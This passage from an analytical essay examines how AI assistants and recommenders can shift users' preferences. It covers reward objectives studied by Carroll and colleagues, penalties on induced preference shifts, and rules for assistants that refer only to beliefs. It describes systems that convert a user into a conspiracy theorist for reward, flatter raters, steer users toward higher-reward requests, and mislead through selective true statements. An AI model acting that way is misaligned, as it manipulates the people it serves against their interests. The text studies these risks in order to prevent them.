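A system that maximizes Bob's reward at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because two steps of enjoyment outweigh his initial objection. If it optimized over only two steps in total, it would leave him alone, since −100 + 100 is less than 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back to the original one. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then over a long enough period this objective will always favour influence.

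### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system acts for at least three steps:

| Objective | How it scores a policy | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his evaluation at each step | Shows conspiracies |
| Final reward | By his evaluation at the end | Shows conspiracies |
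| Initial reward | By his evaluation at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | By the evaluations he would have had without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | By real-time reward, but only among policies that do not influence him | Nothing |
| Myopic | By the immediate reward alone | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | By one evaluation that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
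| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by every evaluation he could come to have, with no further improvement possible for one without loss to another | Nothing |

Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but most of the objectives that lead the system to do nothing fail in other cases. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system optimizing his initial reward would keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system optimizing his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate each step −10. A system optimizing the natural-shifts or myopic objective would also push him into it.

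The constrained and ParetoUD objectives leave Derek alone, but they can rule out helpful influence too. ParetoUD rules out anything that is worse than inaction for any reachable version of the person. Almost any serious advice to the sixteen-year-old might displease someone she could become, so the assistant might have to say nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. The privileged-reward objective can work if the designer picks the right evaluation, but then the designer has to answer the hard question of which evaluation is right in advance.

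The mathematics alone may not determine the right answer. Diana is lying tired on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She objects to nudges while she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy. If her case has the same numbers as Bob's, the two problems are mathematically identical. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, and no objective based only on the numbers can match both judgments.

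Part of the difference may be whether false beliefs caused the change in preferences, which the example leaves out. A cognitive state in this model can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so it combines things that persuasion theory keeps apart. If Bob came to like conspiracy theories because he now believed false ones, we could disregard his new evaluations without judging his values. Diana, however, has not been misled about anything. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes in belief should ideally be modelled separately, and suggest that an objective could evaluate each step by what the person would think if her beliefs were correct. That might distinguish Bob from Diana, but not a girl led by one assistant to love music from a girl led by another to love medicine, if both assistants told only the truth.

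The numbers also have to be comparable across cognitive states. If a system adds up rewards, natural Bob could protect himself from it by reporting −1,000 instead of −100, and conspiracy theorist Bob could then respond with an even larger number. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Dixit and Norman raised about advertising.

### Penalties for changing people

One practical response is to train a system to please people while penalising it for changing what pleases them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users before the dynamic-reward model appeared. They scored the recommendations by the preferences that users had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. One set of results was:

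| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty on shifting preferences, the system scored well only when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. The penalty lowered that score by about 30 percent and greatly improved the other two. This is the effect one would hope for, but simulated users change only in the ways that researchers have programmed.

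An assistant also has no clear baseline for comparison. A video service can reasonably be compared with random recommendations, but if the sixteen-year-old did not ask this assistant, she might ask a friend, a priest or another company's assistant. Carroll and colleagues (2024) admit that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice.

Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward model and treat beliefs and preferences as separate states that both change over time. They divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to improve the user's wellbeing, but only through policies that satisfy constraints. One constraint limits the total conflict between her layers of preference over the interaction. Another limits how much she would regret the interaction, judged by her final preferences.

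Separating beliefs from preferences is an improvement because it would let a system follow different rules for each. But someone happily converted to a cult could satisfy both constraints. Much therefore depends on the other requirements Kanwal and Tran list, which include limiting manipulation and keeping beliefs well grounded. They describe their model as a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much change to allow and find a way to measure it.

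### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should not be trying to satisfy a user's preferences in the first place. Their argument has four main steps:

1. People form preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not the most basic thing an assistant could serve.
2. When values conflict, a person may have no complete ranking of her options. An assistant that acts as if she had one will push her towards choices she has not made.
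3. Preferences change. If a person has only learned more, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. But when her values themselves change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so this gives no guidance.
4. An assistant should therefore meet standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant.

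*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the first step some indirect support. It tested whether rewording the question people were asked could bring their stated preferences closer to what a training method assumes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) One rewording improved the training results, while another, designed for a different assumption, gave mixed results. The preferences developers collect thus depend partly on how they ask, though a better question may simply have made the task clearer.

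Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that RLHF does not really aim at users' preferences, because raters usually judge whether replies are helpful, harmless or truthful rather than what they want for themselves. This complicates the comparison Carroll and colleagues draw between RLHF and the final-reward objective. Their comparison still helps explain why RLHF can produce flattery, since a rater who has just read a flattering reply may judge it more kindly.

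The second step applies to the sixteen-year-old. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against systems that steer people into particular careers because their programming treats those careers as best. On their account, a good assistant would stay neutral about which option is better and help her make an informed choice. It would also let her values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify one reason why a system might steer users even if nobody intended it to. Suppose an assistant's training gives it a reward of 1 for each request for a recipe and 0.5 for each question about careers. Over ten requests, it receives 10 if the user asks only for recipes and 5 if she asks only about careers. A system that maximized the total would gain by steering her toward recipes. They suggest building systems that have no preference between sequences of requests. That would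 remove an incentive to influence her, but the assistant could still do so by accident, and they say it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

The main objection is that "acceptable ways" leaves the hardest part undefined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and think society must set the standards collectively. Their proposal changes who has to decide which ways are acceptable, and it allows the standards to cover how an assistant influences people as well as what they end up wanting.

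### Rules that refer only to beliefs

A developer who wants to write such standards down would find it convenient to mention only beliefs, because auditors can compare beliefs with facts. Some rules about influence can take this form, but others cannot:

| Possible rule for an assistant | Can it refer to beliefs alone? |
|---|---|
| Do not state falsehoods | Yes |
| Do not leave users with a less accurate picture than before | Yes |
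| Do not sway users by wording when the facts stay the same | No, because it also refers to their choices |
| Do not make users want what is easiest to provide | No |
| Let users' values grow without manipulating them | No |

The bank's assistant could obey a rule against falsehoods and still reassure half of the borrowers who faced a fee. The rule about accuracy would forbid this, because those borrowers end up more confident than before that they have no fee.

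The rule about wording needs some evidence about users' choices. Auditors could present the same facts in two ways and check whether users form the same beliefs but make different decisions. They would not need to know which decision was better.

The last two rules need some account of what users want and how they came to want it. Suppose one assistant tells the sixteen-year-old only true things about music, and another tells her only true things about medicine. Both could leave her better informed and so obey every rule about beliefs, even if she ended up with different aims depending on which one she used. No assistant could follow a rule that required it to mention everything worth living for.

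A developer could add a rule about how the assistant influences users, such as never doing so in a way it would have to hide from them. This would forbid secret flattery but allow open encouragement. But the rule depends on what users would object to if they knew, and conversations can change users' preferences about being influenced.

### Using the model for part of a conversation

The best argument for keeping information design is that people ask assistants many factual questions. For these, the theory identifies what to measure: the facts of each case, how often the assistant gives each reply, and what users believe afterwards. It also shows how an assistant could mislead people without saying anything false. Dütting and colleagues' version extends the theory to brand language that shifts users' starting beliefs, as long as that language does not change their utilities.

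The model is useful even where it fails, because researchers can use the tests based on informed receivers and on averages to look for signs that an assistant is doing more than informing people. Dynamic-reward models offer no comparable test, because in them a cognitive state can include anything that affects a person's evaluations.

Critics could reply that the model is falsely reassuring. A company could cite the guarantee about free information after checking that its assistant's statements were accurate, without checking whether users knew the signal or kept the same utilities. It could also describe any change in a user's values as self-discovery by treating her tastes as part of the state.

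Conversations cannot always be divided into factual and value-shaping parts, because one message can both inform a user and change what she values. Suppose the sixteen-year-old asks what nurses earn, how long they train and whether they can work abroad. The assistant answers each question accurately, and after a week of this, nursing has become the career she thinks about most. A reviewer who checked each answer separately would find nothing wrong. To find out whether the assistant had changed what she cared about, researchers would need to follow users like her for months and compare them with others who had received the same facts in a different order or from a different source.
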